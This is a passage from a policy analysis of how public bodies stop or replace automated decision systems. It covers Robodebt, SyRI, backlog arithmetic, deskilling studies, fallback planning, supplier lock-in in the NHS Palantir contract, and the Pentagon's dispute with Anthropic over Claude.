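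Two court cases finally forced the government to address whether the debts were lawful. Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in February 2019, and in March government lawyers advised that averaging could not establish the debt. The department recalculated it to zero, hoping to end the case, but also agreed to seek advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser. Stuart Robert, who became the responsible minister in May, later testified that the department had not shown him the lawyers' advice when he arrived (InDaily's *Morrison Govt minister denies dismissing advice that robodebt was illegal* (2023)).

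In September 2019 the Solicitor-General confirmed that averaging alone could not prove a debt. On 19 November Robert announced that the government would stop raising debts solely on that basis. Eight days later the Federal Court set aside a debt in the second case, brought by Deanna Amato.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies have draft legal advice finalised within three months or record why they chose not to. Under that rule, someone would have had to put their name to the decision on the law firm's draft by November 2018, a year before the scheme was stopped.

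### The Netherlands: a court strikes at the law

Officials at the Dutch social affairs ministry devised SyRI (System Risk Indication) in 2014. Four local authorities used it to draw up lists of suspects, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government's fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020). SyRI was separate from the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud.

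The claimants listed in the judgment of The Hague District Court (2020) include a human rights lawyers' committee, privacy groups, a national council of benefit clients and two individuals. Their case dates from 2018. ASIL reports that Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, told the court that SyRI posed significant potential threats to human rights, "in particular for the poorest in society".

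On 5 February 2020 the Hague District Court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*). The claimants, a group of privacy organisations, had challenged the legal basis of the whole system, which made the case hard to settle quietly. Taking one name off a list would not have satisfied them, whereas Australia's department could try to end Masterton's case by cancelling one debt.

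### Why the stops came late

Promised savings explain part of the Australian delay. The government expected the package that contained Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly from the scheme itself, so dropping it would have left a budget shortfall. But the department eventually realised that the savings would never arrive, and it kept averaging incomes anyway. Money may have mattered in Michigan too, where a critic quoted in The Guardian's *Michigan unemployment agency made 20,000 false fraud accusations* (2016) accused the state of balancing its books at the expense of the poor. Even so, the agency gave up automatic fraud findings within two years. Savings explain less about SyRI, since a list of suspects brings in no money until an investigator confirms a case.

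Unclear ownership fits fairly well as an explanation for the order of the three stops. In Michigan, one agency ran the system and could change it. In Australia, one department ran the scheme while another held the legal advice against it, and each could rely on the other's assurances. A ministry backed SyRI and local authorities used it, so if one authority had given it up, the others could still have used it. But despite the divided ownership in Australia, the January 2017 pause shows that Human Services could stop the online system when it wanted to.

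Weak evidence is the least convincing explanation for the delays. Michigan stopped using its system before it had measured the error rate, and the Dutch court ruled on privacy, so nobody had to count false accusations. By late January 2017, according to Australia's own figures, 76% of people who had been through the online system had debts based on averaging. The evidence was good enough, but it was in unpublished tribunal decisions, a draft opinion and complaints from people whom officials did not have to believe.

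In Australia, Human Services kept averaging incomes for as long as nobody settled whether it was legal. Lawyers at Social Services had reached much the same conclusion in 2014 as the Solicitor-General did in 2019. But the 2019 opinion came from the government's senior legal adviser when a court was about to hear the argument, and the averaging stopped about two months later. Perez's fourth question, whose knowledge counts, explains more of the delay in stopping the scheme than the third.

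Fear of harming people by stopping a system can't explain much of the delay either. None of the functions that were stopped paid benefits, so stopping them only postponed the recovery of some genuine debts. A system that pays people would be harder to stop, because they could lose money they need for rent.

In Australia and Michigan, the body running the system could have halted it at any time, but nothing obliged it to do so when the warnings came. An agency can create that obligation by setting a trigger in advance. For example, it could commit to suspending automatic fraud findings whenever fewer than half of those appealed are upheld. In Michigan, 8% of appealed findings were upheld, which would have triggered a suspension. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so a low figure doesn't prove that most findings are wrong, but it would justify a pause while staff check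 a random sample of the findings that nobody appealed.

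## Doing the work without the system

A rule that suspends automatic findings when too many fail on appeal only helps if the office can manage without the system while staff look for the fault. How long the office can manage depends mostly on how many cases the fallback handles each week. If the fallback handles too few, the queue grows until the manager feels forced to turn the system back on, even if nobody has fixed the fault.

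### How fast the queue grows

The basic formula is:

growth in the backlog per week = new cases per week − cases the fallback can handle per week

An invented benefits office, larger than Joan's, receives 10,000 claims a week. Its AI system settles 7,000 of them. Staff settle the other 3,000 and could settle up to 3,500. When the system stops, the backlog grows by 10,000 − 3,500 = 6,500 claims a week. After four weeks, 26,000 claims are waiting.

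Restoring the system stops the queue from growing but does not clear it. The system goes back to settling 7,000 new claims a week and staff 3,000, which leaves staff time to decide 500 old claims a week. If people must decide all 26,000 old claims, clearing them takes 52 weeks, or thirteen weeks for each week of suspension.

The office clears the backlog much faster if the restored system can safely handle its usual 70 per cent of the waiting claims. The system then settles 18,200, and staff need about 16 weeks to settle the other 7,800. But the office may have suspended the system because it got such claims wrong, and some claimants' incomes and addresses will have changed during the wait. The manager should have staff check a sample of the waiting claims before assuming the system can handle 70 per cent of them.

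The figure of 3,500 claims a week also needs checking, because staff may reach it with the help of the system that is about to stop. An office can only learn its real fallback capacity by timing people who are working without the system. The caseworker in Joan's office went from nine files a day to twenty-five because a model summarised them for her. If staff in the larger office rely on summaries just as heavily, and the stop removes those as well, their capacity falls from 3,500 claims a week to 1,260, and the backlog after four weeks is almost 35,000.

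### Who waits

The office can reduce the harm without shortening the queue. Say one claim in ten is urgent because the person could lose her home or go without medicine. If staff take claims in order of arrival, after four weeks they have settled 14,000 and left 26,000 waiting, about 2,600 of them urgent. If they take urgent claims first, they can settle all 1,000 that arrive each week, along with 2,500 others. After four weeks, 26,000 claims are still waiting, but none of them is urgent.

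This makes the other claimants wait longer, and some of their cases become urgent as their savings run out. Staff therefore have to sort the queue more than once, which leaves less time for deciding claims. The office also needs a way to sort that doesn't depend on the suspended system.

A manager who watches only the total number of claims waiting may have staff settle the quickest ones first. If the 7,000 claims that usually go to the AI are simple and take half as long as the rest, staff could settle all of them each week and leave the 3,000 difficult ones. After four weeks the queue would hold 12,000 claims with sixty-page medical files, and clearing them would take as many hours as clearing 24,000 simple ones.

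### Whether people can still do the work

Staff who have worked with an AI system for years may do the job less well without it, a loss known as deskilling. Some of the most direct measurements come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before they introduced an AI tool and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations (226 of 795) and 22.4% of the later ones (145 of 648), a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors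 had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist.

The study suggests that doctors who constantly use such tools can become less motivated and less focused, Scientific American reports. The problem may be a change in how doctors look rather than lost knowledge, since a doctor who expects the tool to mark a growth may search less of the screen herself.

The study was observational, so it can't establish that the tool caused the fall. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the before and after periods were not assigned at random, that each lasted only three months and that all four centres were in one country. A change in the patients, the season or a trend already under way could explain some of the difference. After statistical adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower. The fall was larger in centres that had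 started with higher detection rates. The researchers took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are affected, but unusually high rates also tend to drop back by chance.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a removal. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The trial counted examinations that found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more.

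| Doctors | Before the tool | With the tool | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 past colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the tool. After it was removed, their rate was about the same as before they had it, once the analysis adjusted for which doctors had done the examinations. The experienced doctors' rate did not change significantly in any phase. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when their unaided work got worse, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it.

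The trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The trial ran from November 2021 to June 2025, and general learning over that time could have hidden some decline in that group. For the experienced doctors, the result is compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. The Polish estimate ranges from an 11% to a 47% fall, so a fall of 15 or 20% would fit both studies, although they measured slightly different things. Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held steady after the tool's introduction, but learning over time makes that result harder to interpret too.

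The Norwegian doctors knew from the start that the tool would be removed. A sudden outage or a court ban would be harder for staff, because they could not prepare for the date and would have to take on the whole workload at once.

None of these studies measured caseworkers, who may lose more skill than doctors. The doctors still carried out every examination themselves, but staff in the larger office never see the 7,000 claims that the AI settles, and new recruits may never learn to decide such claims. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, uses "capability debris" to mean lost expertise that an organisation wrongly expects to return once a system is gone. The organisation may lack skilled staff, their unwritten knowledge, and confidence in human decisions. The paper offers a concept rather than new data, but it identifies a loss that a trial of 13 practising doctors could not measure. Even if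 each person's skill returns within weeks, the office has to replace the people who left.

The Polish result matters to an office planning for an AI tool to be stopped, because its staff will then have to work unaided. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre set out one possible response to the result, "who cares if more cancer is identified" with AI, and this view is reasonable as long as the tool is on.

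### What can take the system's place

The Government of the Netherlands' *AI Impact Assessment* (2024) lists an "alternative procedure" under risk management, as a separate item from preventing the risk. An office has five main options for such a procedure.

| Fallback | What the office needs beforehand | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Manual work | Trained staff, written instructions and access to the files | Slow, and staff may be out of practice |
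| Simple rules | A tested rule for plain cases | Repeats any mistake in every case it covers |
| An older system | A working copy with current benefit rates and live data | Goes out of date, as does the knowledge of how to run it |
| A second model | A contract, a connection and tests on the office's own cases | May have the same fault as the first |
| A pause | A safe state and extended deadlines | Settles nothing |

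Manual work handles unusual cases best, but in the example staff can process only about a third of the claims. If the office wrote a simple rule to renew benefits for people whose circumstances haven't changed, and it safely settled 4,000 claims a week, the backlog would grow by 2,500 a week instead of 6,500. A four-week stop would then leave 10,000 claims waiting, which staff could clear in 20 weeks rather than 52.

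A simple rule can still cause harm, as Robodebt's income averaging did. An emergency rule does less damage if it can only approve claims or pass them to a person, not refuse benefits or raise debts.

An older system is attractive because staff once knew it, but someone has to keep updating it. If benefit rates rose in April and nobody changed the old program, it will underpay every claimant. A second model can do more of the work than a rule can, but switching models causes its own problems. If both models learned from the same past decisions, they may also treat the same people unfairly.

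A pause suits work that can wait, such as debt recovery or drawing up a list of fraud suspects. A complete pause on new benefit claims would leave 40,000 people waiting after four weeks.

A mixture is probably best. The example office could use the rule to renew the simple cases, assign staff to the urgent and difficult ones, and give everyone else an advance.

### Paying for spare staff

An office that keeps enough people to do all the work by hand saves no posts by using AI. If one person settles 50 claims a week, the example office has 70 caseworkers and would need 200 without the system. The system therefore saves 130 posts, and keeping 200 people in case it is stopped would cancel that saving.

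A smaller reserve costs much less and still greatly shortens the recovery. With 20 more caseworkers, the office could settle 4,500 claims a week. A four-week stop would then leave 22,000 claims waiting instead of 26,000. After the restart, staff would have time for 1,500 claims from the queue each week instead of 500, so they could clear it in under 15 weeks instead of a year. The office would still save 110 of the 130 posts.

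In ordinary weeks, these 20 people could decide a random 1,000 of the system's claims by hand before seeing its answers. This would keep them in practice and show the office how often they disagree with the system.

Several offices could also share a reserve team, provided that they rarely need it at the same time. That may not hold for offices that use the same supplier's model, because they may all lose it at once. Before a stop begins, the team would also need accounts in every office and some knowledge of each one's rules.

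Rehearsals need few extra staff but can create a backlog. If the example office worked without its system for one day, 2,000 claims would arrive and staff would settle 700. Staff have spare capacity for 500 claims a week, so the other 1,300 would take thirteen working days to clear. A monthly rehearsal would therefore keep the office behind for more than half of every month. It would do better to give staff 500 randomly chosen claims each week.

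Practice alone may not preserve skill. The Polish doctors did an average of 34 unaided colonoscopies each in the three months after the tool was introduced, and their detection rate still fell. An office should therefore measure the speed and accuracy of its manual decisions, which would also give auditors figures to check.

### Canada's contingency rule

Canada has required some federal departments to plan for the loss of an automated decision system. An early version of the rule called for "contingency plans and backup systems", depending on the system's impact level, according to the law firm Osler's *Government of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Government of Canada's *DADM 3rd review Phase 1 consultation* later proposed aligning the wording with security policy.

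The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required "system recovery strategies, business continuity plans, and other relevant security controls" in case a system became unavailable, but only for systems in the two highest of the four impact levels.

The rule may no longer be in force. The Government of Canada's November 2024 draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, left out both the continuity clause and the matching row in the table of requirements. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. Its summary of the main changes, in *Progress on AI in government*, covers transparency, senior accountability and testing, but not continuity.

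The numbering of the amended directive suggests that the continuity clause survived. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in October 2025, cites the directive's clauses on gender-based analysis and legal advice by number, and those numbers leave room for three clauses in between. The 2023 text had three clauses in that position, including the one on continuity, while the draft had two. The third could be a different clause, so a department should check the text in force. Even if the continuity clause was removed, the duty may remain, because the 2023 version referred departments to a separate directive on security management.

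The 2023 wording also has gaps. A recovery strategy brings the same system back, which helps after a power cut but not when a department has suspended it for making bad decisions. The directive's training requirement covers how the system works and how to oversee it, but not how to decide cases without it. A department could also meet the continuity requirement with a plan for staff to process claims manually, even if they could handle only a third of them.

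A stricter rule would require each department to state how many cases arrive each week, how many its fallback has handled in a test, and how large a backlog the service can tolerate. If the example office could tolerate a backlog of 13,000 claims, it would have to state that it can do without its system for two weeks.

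## How dependence on a supplier makes removal costly

An office can rely on a fallback for a few weeks without its AI system. To remove the system for good, it has to find another permanent way to do the work, which is harder when a supplier provides the system. Suppose Joan's office buys its risk score and medical summaries from the same company. The contract lets the office leave, but over five years the product has become tied to the office in ten ways, and each would take work to undo.

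| Layer | What ties the office to the supplier | What it would have to rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Data formats | Past claims sit in the supplier's own file structure | A converted copy, checked field by field |
| Connectors | Small programs link the product to the payment and post systems | Each link, with tests that it carries the right data |
| Prompts and tuned models | Staff wrote instructions for this model, and the supplier trained it on the office's cases | New instructions and a newly trained model |
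| Test sets | The cases for checking the system, with their correct answers, sit in the supplier's tools | A new set, with answers that caseworkers agree on |
| Identity and permissions | The supplier's login system controls who may see which files | Every account, role and access rule |
| Security approval | Security staff have cleared this product and no other | A new assessment, before any real claim reaches the new product |
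| Staff habits | Caseworkers know the screens and the typical errors | Training, and some months of slower work |
| Custom software | The supplier's engineers built the office's reports on top of the product | The reports, or at least the parts that need the product |
| Bundled pricing | The score comes in one package with email and storage | A separate budget, since dropping one part may save nothing |
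| Contract dates | The office can leave only at set points, after giving notice | A timetable that has the replacement ready by then |

Copying the data out may be easier than preserving its meaning, which was built into the old product. If status code 7 means "waiting for a surgeon's letter" in the old system and "closed" in the new one, Joan's claim drops out of the queue even though nobody decided to close it.

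The office can take its prompts to a new supplier, since a prompt is only a written instruction to a model. But staff will have shaped them around one model's weaknesses, perhaps by adding a line telling it not to leave out the dates of operations, and another model will have different weaknesses. A tuned model, which the supplier made by training its own model further on the office's past cases, is harder to move because it usually works only inside the supplier's product. The office may keep the cases, but it has to pay again to train another model on them.

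Test sets are easy to forget, but without one the office can't tell whether the new model is better than the old one. Suppose it wants 500 medical files with agreed summaries, and two caseworkers each spend twenty minutes on every file. That takes about 333 hours, or nine weeks of one person's time, before testing can begin.

Many of these jobs can't start until others are finished. The office can't try the new model on real files until security staff have approved it, and it can't train caseworkers until the new screens are built. An order from senior officials doesn't remove these delays. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) notes that the US military has reportedly struggled to remove Anthropic's model Claude from critical systems, even though the government blacklisted the company.

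### Free upgrades that agencies went on to pay for

A supplier may itself pay for much of what makes a customer dependent on it. In 2021, after a series of cyberattacks on the US government, President Joe Biden asked technology companies for help. Microsoft pledged $150 million in technical services and let federal agencies use the security tools in its G5 licence free for up to a year. The retail price of G5 is nearly 60% higher than that of G3, the licence many federal employees had. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, investigated the offer in late 2024 and interviewed eight former Microsoft employees who had worked on it.

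According to the former salespeople, Microsoft's consultants worked inside the agencies, installed the tools and trained staff to use them. Salespeople advised agencies to save money by dropping competitors' products, which they called redundant. An agency that wanted to leave at the end of the free period would then have had to buy such products again, install them and retrain its staff. The former salespeople said that every Defense Department customer that accepted the offer, including all the military branches, went on to pay for G5. Rivals also needed the government's security authorisation to sell it cloud services. Several still going through that process told ProPublica that contracts had become scarce.

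Microsoft replied that agencies had been free to use other suppliers and that nothing guaranteed they would buy. The Defense Department said it had evaluated several vendors, and John Sherman, its chief information officer at the time, said of Microsoft's product that "we knew it worked". The renewals can't settle who is right, because an agency would renew a good product and also a mediocre one that it couldn't afford to leave. Most of the former employees spoke anonymously, and one who gave his name, Karan Sondhi, now works for a competitor. Still, three people from the sales side told ProPublica that a Microsoft vice president had asked for forecasts of which customers would be paying once the offer ended. (Microsoft called forecasting routine.)

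Agencies are now getting AI on similar terms. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the US government, runs OneGov, a programme that seeks common prices for all agencies. In September 2025 GSA (2025) announced a OneGov agreement that makes Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, free for up to 12 months. The free period is for customers with a G5 licence, including the agencies that moved to that licence under the earlier offer. GSA estimated that the agreement could save $3.1 billion in its first year, including savings from discounts on cloud and other services.

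Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, compares the recent AI agreements with the earlier upgrades and warns that there is "no such thing as a free lunch". The comparison is inexact because an assistant that drafts emails should be easier to give up than security software on every laptop, at least until caseworkers depend on the assistant to read medical files. An agency could also accept the free year and remain able to leave, but it would have to keep its old product running, store its own prompts and test cases, and find out the price after the free year before installing anything.

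### When a deployer stays

An office that would be better off with another supplier may still have good reason to stay. On cost alone, it stays when:

yearly gain from leaving × years left < migration cost + expected disruption

The yearly gain is what the office would save, or do better, with the alternative. The years left are how long it would otherwise keep using the present system. Expected disruption is the cost of a failed changeover multiplied by the chance of failure.

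If another supplier would save Joan's office £2 million a year, and the office expects to need the system for three more years, switching would save £6 million. Migration would cost £5 million, and a 10% chance of a failed changeover costing £20 million adds an expected £2 million. The office stays with its current supplier because the expected cost of switching, £7 million, is more than the savings.

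The supplier can do the same calculation. It could raise its price by £300,000 a year and still keep the office as a customer, because the office would then gain only £6.9 million by leaving.

The decision depends largely on how far ahead the office looks. With four years left, leaving gains £8 million, which is more than the £7 million cost of moving, so the office should leave. If it looks only to the end of the next three-year contract, it sees a gain of just £6 million and could renew, then do the same twice more. After nine years it would have given up £18 million to avoid spending £7 million.

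Preparation can also change whether an office leaves its supplier. If the office had documented its connectors and kept its own test set, migration might cost £3.5 million instead of £5 million. The total would then fall to £5.5 million, which is low enough for the office to leave.

The calculation so far leaves out harm caused by the system itself. Suppose the risk score wrongly delays 1,000 claims a year, and each delay costs the claimant £500 in late-rent charges and borrowing. That is £500,000 a year, or £1.5 million over three years. Adding this to the £6 million brings the benefit of leaving to £7.5 million, so the office should leave.

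The office's finance team is likely to leave this harm out because it falls on claimants and appears in no budget. The supplier has no reason to mention it. The manager may know about it, but she would have to answer for a failed changeover and probably won't have to answer for a thousand late payments spread over a year. The £20 million may already include claimants' losses from disruption. If the office counts what Joan would lose in a botched migration, it also has to count what she loses now. And if the system is unlawful, as income averaging was in Australia, the office can't justify keeping it by pointing to the cost of removing it.

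### The NHS Federated Data Platform

The National Health Service (NHS) in England has a national Federated Data Platform on which AI tools can run, though the platform is not itself an AI system that makes decisions about patients. It brings together information that hospitals keep in separate systems, so that staff can see, for instance, what a patient's surgery requires and which operating theatres are free. Each hospital trust has its own version, according to Powell's briefing for MPs, *What’s happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (2026). The Department of Health and Social Care's *Palantir* (2026) sets out rules for AI systems within the platform, whichever company supplies them. A trust that builds its own AI tool there still depends on the company that runs the platform.

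Palantir, a US data analytics firm, began working for the NHS during the pandemic under an emergency contract for £1, according to *Nine reasons why the NHS should ditch Palantir* (Colbert and Chowdhury, 2026). In June 2023 NHS England (2023) gave Palantir a further twelve-month contract, worth £24.9 million, to support the "safe transition and exit from the incumbent supplier" to the winner of a new competition, which Palantir then won. The £24.9 million is a rough guide to what a year of changeover costs, though it presumably also paid for keeping the existing service going.

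NHS England awarded the Federated Data Platform contract in November 2023 to a group led by Palantir, with Accenture, PwC, NECS and Carnall Farrar as partners. Oracle and IBM were among the losing bidders, according to Digital Health's *NHS England awards £330m Federated Data Platform contract to Palantir* (2023). The £330 million was a seven-year forecast and "not a committed amount" (NHS England, 2024). The firm commitment covered three years, which Digital Health's *NHSE publishes heavily redacted Palantir FDP contract* (2024) valued at £182 million. NHS England could then extend the contract by two years and twice more by one year, up to March 2031. The end of the first three years, in early 2027, became known as the "break clause".

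NHS England had tried to avoid lock-in. Its *Contract explainer* lists the short commitment, the right to export data at any time, terms for migrating to another supplier, and NHS staff who maintain many of the national tools. Hospitals' patient records remain the primary record. The NHS also owns the software it commissions, including the data model that defines what each field means, which should prevent the kind of mix-up that could lose Joan's claim.

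Palantir owns Foundry, the product on which the platform runs, so the tools the NHS owns may not work without it, and a new supplier would have to adapt or rebuild them. The platform also depends on other companies. For one national product, NHS England (2025) lists Amazon as the cloud host and IQVIA as the provider of the privacy software. Cloud hosting also creates lock-in, and a report published by Vanderbilt Law School lists high switching costs among five failures of the cloud market.

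On 3 June 2026 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee named lock-in as one of four barriers to digital government. *Rewiring the state* (2026), the committee's report, found that the public sector depends on a few large companies, such as Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and that the government is "worryingly comfortable" with this. According to Hoeksma (2026), in *Pressure mounts from MPs on Palantir's role in the NHS*, the committee recommended using the break clause in Palantir's NHS contract and replacing the platform with one built in-house or by UK-owned companies.

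Two days later, in a written answer, the Department of Health and Social Care (2026) accepted that another supplier could "in principle" do the same job, but said that a safe move would take planning, time and resources. In a second answer that day, the Department of Health and Social Care (2026) confirmed that NHS England could end the contract for convenience, meaning without any fault by Palantir. The dispute was therefore over whether the NHS could manage the move in practice.

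### What the platform does for patients

Leaving the platform would hurt patients only to the extent that it helps them or that hospitals can't work without it. By June 2026, 168 trusts had signed up. The government credited the platform with better use of operating theatres, faster cancer diagnosis and quicker discharge from hospital, and ministers repeatedly cited 111,000 additional patients treated.

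The published figures compared hospitals before and after they adopted the tools. Health Tech World's *MPs urge health minister to drop Palantir data platform* reports that NHS England later conceded it couldn't "draw conclusions about cause and effect" from the figures, because it hadn't controlled for any other changes. On 3 July the Office for Statistics Regulation said it was reviewing the claims. According to Hoeksma, more than 100 NHS data analysts wrote to MPs saying the platform put data quality and patient trust at risk.

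Some of the critics' evidence has the same weakness. The campaign group Foxglove, which wants Palantir out of the NHS, says a third of the trusts using the platform's tools were doing fewer operations than before. A trust might do fewer operations because surgeons left or a ward closed, so the drop doesn't show that the tools failed.

The doubt about benefits weakens one argument for keeping the platform. Louis Mosley, who helps lead Palantir in the UK, said that using the break clause would "harm patient care", according to Digital Health's *Government considers use of break clause in Palantir NHS contract* (2026). Without evidence of how much the platform helps patients, nobody can show how much they would lose if it were removed. But removal would cause some disruption even if the platform had improved nothing. A hospital that schedules its operations through the platform would need another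 method on the day it is removed, and the staff who ran the old one may have left.

### Four months or twenty-four

In early November 2026 the Financial Times reported that a ministerial review had found it impractical to replace Palantir's software within four months, and that ministers had concluded removal would be "too disruptive" (cited in Marsden, 2026, *Palantir’s controversial NHS contract*).

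Hegarty (2026) called the four-month argument "nonsense" in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir's NHS contract*, written for Foxglove. Foxglove reads section 5 of Schedule 8.5 as obliging Palantir to keep supporting the service for up to 24 months after the contract ends. NHS England's *FDP Services Agreement* (2023) lists Schedule 8.5 as "Exit Management", and the health department has said that these provisions would apply if the contract ended. The 24-month limit comes from Foxglove's account of the contract, which NHS England published with heavy redactions.

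If Foxglove is right, the NHS could have let the contract end in March 2027, relied on Palantir's exit support, and finished moving to a replacement by March 2029, so it didn't need one in four months.

On 16 November the health minister James Frith told MPs that the contract would instead continue until March 2029. The government said this was for continuity of care, according to EveryDoctor's *Palantir and the NHS*. Stan (2026) reports in *UK to end Palantir’s NHS data platform contract in 2029, not now* that a competition for a new contract will start in the second half of 2027 and should take 18 months. Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" and said the NHS should avoid being locked into any single technology, but did not say whether Palantir may bid again.

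Ending the contract and extending it could therefore both have kept Palantir's software running until the same month, but ending it would have made that month a deadline to stop using the software. The extension leaves two more one-year options, and trusts can keep building on Foundry in the meantime. Ministers may have had sound reasons to prefer the extension. Support during an exit could cost more than the normal service or cover less of it, and a supplier that is losing the contract has less reason to send its best engineers.

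They may also have feared a lawsuit. Hoeksma recalls that ending Fujitsu's NHS contract in 2008 led to ten years of litigation and cost the government £700 million. Declining to extend a contract after its committed term is probably much safer than ending it early.

The new timetable leaves little time for a changeover. If the competition starts on 1 July 2027, it will finish at the start of January 2029, three months before the contract ends, but a December start would push the finish to June 2029, after the contract has ended. Ministers thought four months too short for a changeover in 2026, so unless the 18 months includes the move, the NHS will need either the exit support or another extension. An independent review of the platform, led by Imperial College London, isn't due to deliver its final report until 2029, which is probably too late to shape the competition.

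Campaigners want the NHS to write its exit plan now, before it has picked a new supplier. The Doctors' Association UK's *Palantir* (2026) backs a joint statement that calls for this and asks trusts to stop expanding their use of the platform. Every tool that a trust builds on Foundry before 2029 could add to the cost of migration, which is a reason for both requests. Stopping expansion would also deny hospitals any new tools that work. Writing an exit plan would not, and much of the plan, such as a list of every tool and connector, would be the same whichever supplier wins.

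Hegarty (2026), in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*, writes that lock-in "looks disturbingly like what has now happened". Ministers came close to describing lock-in themselves when they said they wanted to avoid over-dependence but extended the contract because leaving was too disruptive. If the 2027 competition draws serious rival bids and the NHS can move to the winner, that would be good evidence that the lock-in was temporary.

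### Customer or hostage

Mullins's essay *From Customer to Hostage* (2026) traces such dependence to how the US federal government buys technology. Mullins argues that the government treats technology like pencils or office furniture, as something to order and put in place, and sees its own role as unimportant. It has come to rely on suppliers for both the technology and the ability to use it. Mullins dates the shift to the belief in private markets that spread in the 1970s and 1980s, and to the Clinton administration's later decisions to decentralise technology buying and encourage outsourcing.

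Mullins's main example is a US Air Force logistics system. The Air Force turned to Oracle and the Computer Sciences Corporation in 2004, and the project was cancelled eight years and a billion dollars later. The Institute for Defense Analyses found that the deepest cause was that people "had insufficient expertise in what they were buying". It added that possibly nobody in the world had known how long the system would take or what it would cost.

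The case is weak evidence of lock-in because the Air Force did withdraw, but it supports the point about expertise. An office that doesn't understand its system can't estimate the cost of migration or the chance of a failed changeover, so it either can't work out the cost of removal or has to accept the supplier's figures.

Agencies have reasons to tie a service closely to one supplier. Steve Faehl, who leads security for Microsoft's federal business, told ProPublica that a single package spares agencies the trouble of many contracts and closes the security gaps left by a "patchwork of solutions". If Joan's office bought its score, summaries and payment software from three companies, it would need connectors between them, and when a payment went missing each company could blame the others. Mullins also accepts that large integrated systems repay their cost only if they cover a whole organisation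 and change how people work, which makes them hard to replace.

Organisations can integrate technology closely without handing over control, though. Mullins cites a 2007 study of banks by the consultancy McKinsey, which found that efficiency depended on how well technology fitted a bank's core work, and that the best performers spent less on outsourced IT. The NHS has kept some control by having its own staff build and maintain many of the platform's national tools.

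Integration with one supplier can be worth its price if the system works well. Suppose a single package saves Joan's office £1 million a year but adds £4 million to the cost of leaving. If the office leaves after ten years, it is £6 million better off. If it discovers in the second year that the score is treating people unfairly and needs to leave then, it has saved at most £2 million and must pay the extra £4 million, which leaves it at least £2 million worse off.

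## Losing an AI model at short notice

A public body can lose an AI model on a date someone else chooses, whereas NHS England could spend months debating when to leave Palantir. A supplier may retire an old model or suspend a customer that it thinks has broken its terms. A government may order its agencies to drop a supplier, or order the supplier to cut off its customers.

The contract determines how much warning the office gets and who pays. Suppose the supplier of the medical summaries in Joan's office must give 60 days' notice before it retires a model but may suspend service at once if the law requires it. The contract also caps the supplier's liability at a year's fees, £400,000. If service stops overnight and the office spends £900,000 on overtime and temporary staff, the office bears at least £500,000. It may bear the full amount, since a supplier that obeys a government order has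 not necessarily broken the contract.

The US government caused two such losses in 2026, both involving Anthropic's Claude models. In February it told its own agencies to stop using Claude. In June it issued an order about two new Claude models, and Anthropic withdrew them from every customer.

### Why the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

Claude was the first AI model that the Pentagon approved for its classified networks. Until early 2026 it was also the only large language model publicly known to work there, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Palantir hosted it. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told the magazine that Claude sat on top of existing software and had no connection to weapons. But staff used Anthropic's coding tool to build parts of Maven, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, according to a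 Reuters report republished in Air Force Times.

Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, and in February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion. Anthropic refused, arguing that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights.

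Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026) reports that the Pentagon said it had no intention of using AI in either way but needed models "for all lawful purposes". It objected to a private company setting limits beyond the law, and it feared losing the model during an operation. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive mission abroad, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company "would cause their software to stop working". Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

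The Pentagon had reason to fear a sudden stop, because it had only one model on its classified networks. But its threats were hard to reconcile with each other. It warned that it might label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and also that it might use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to compel the company to let it use Claude.

### Seven months to remove Claude

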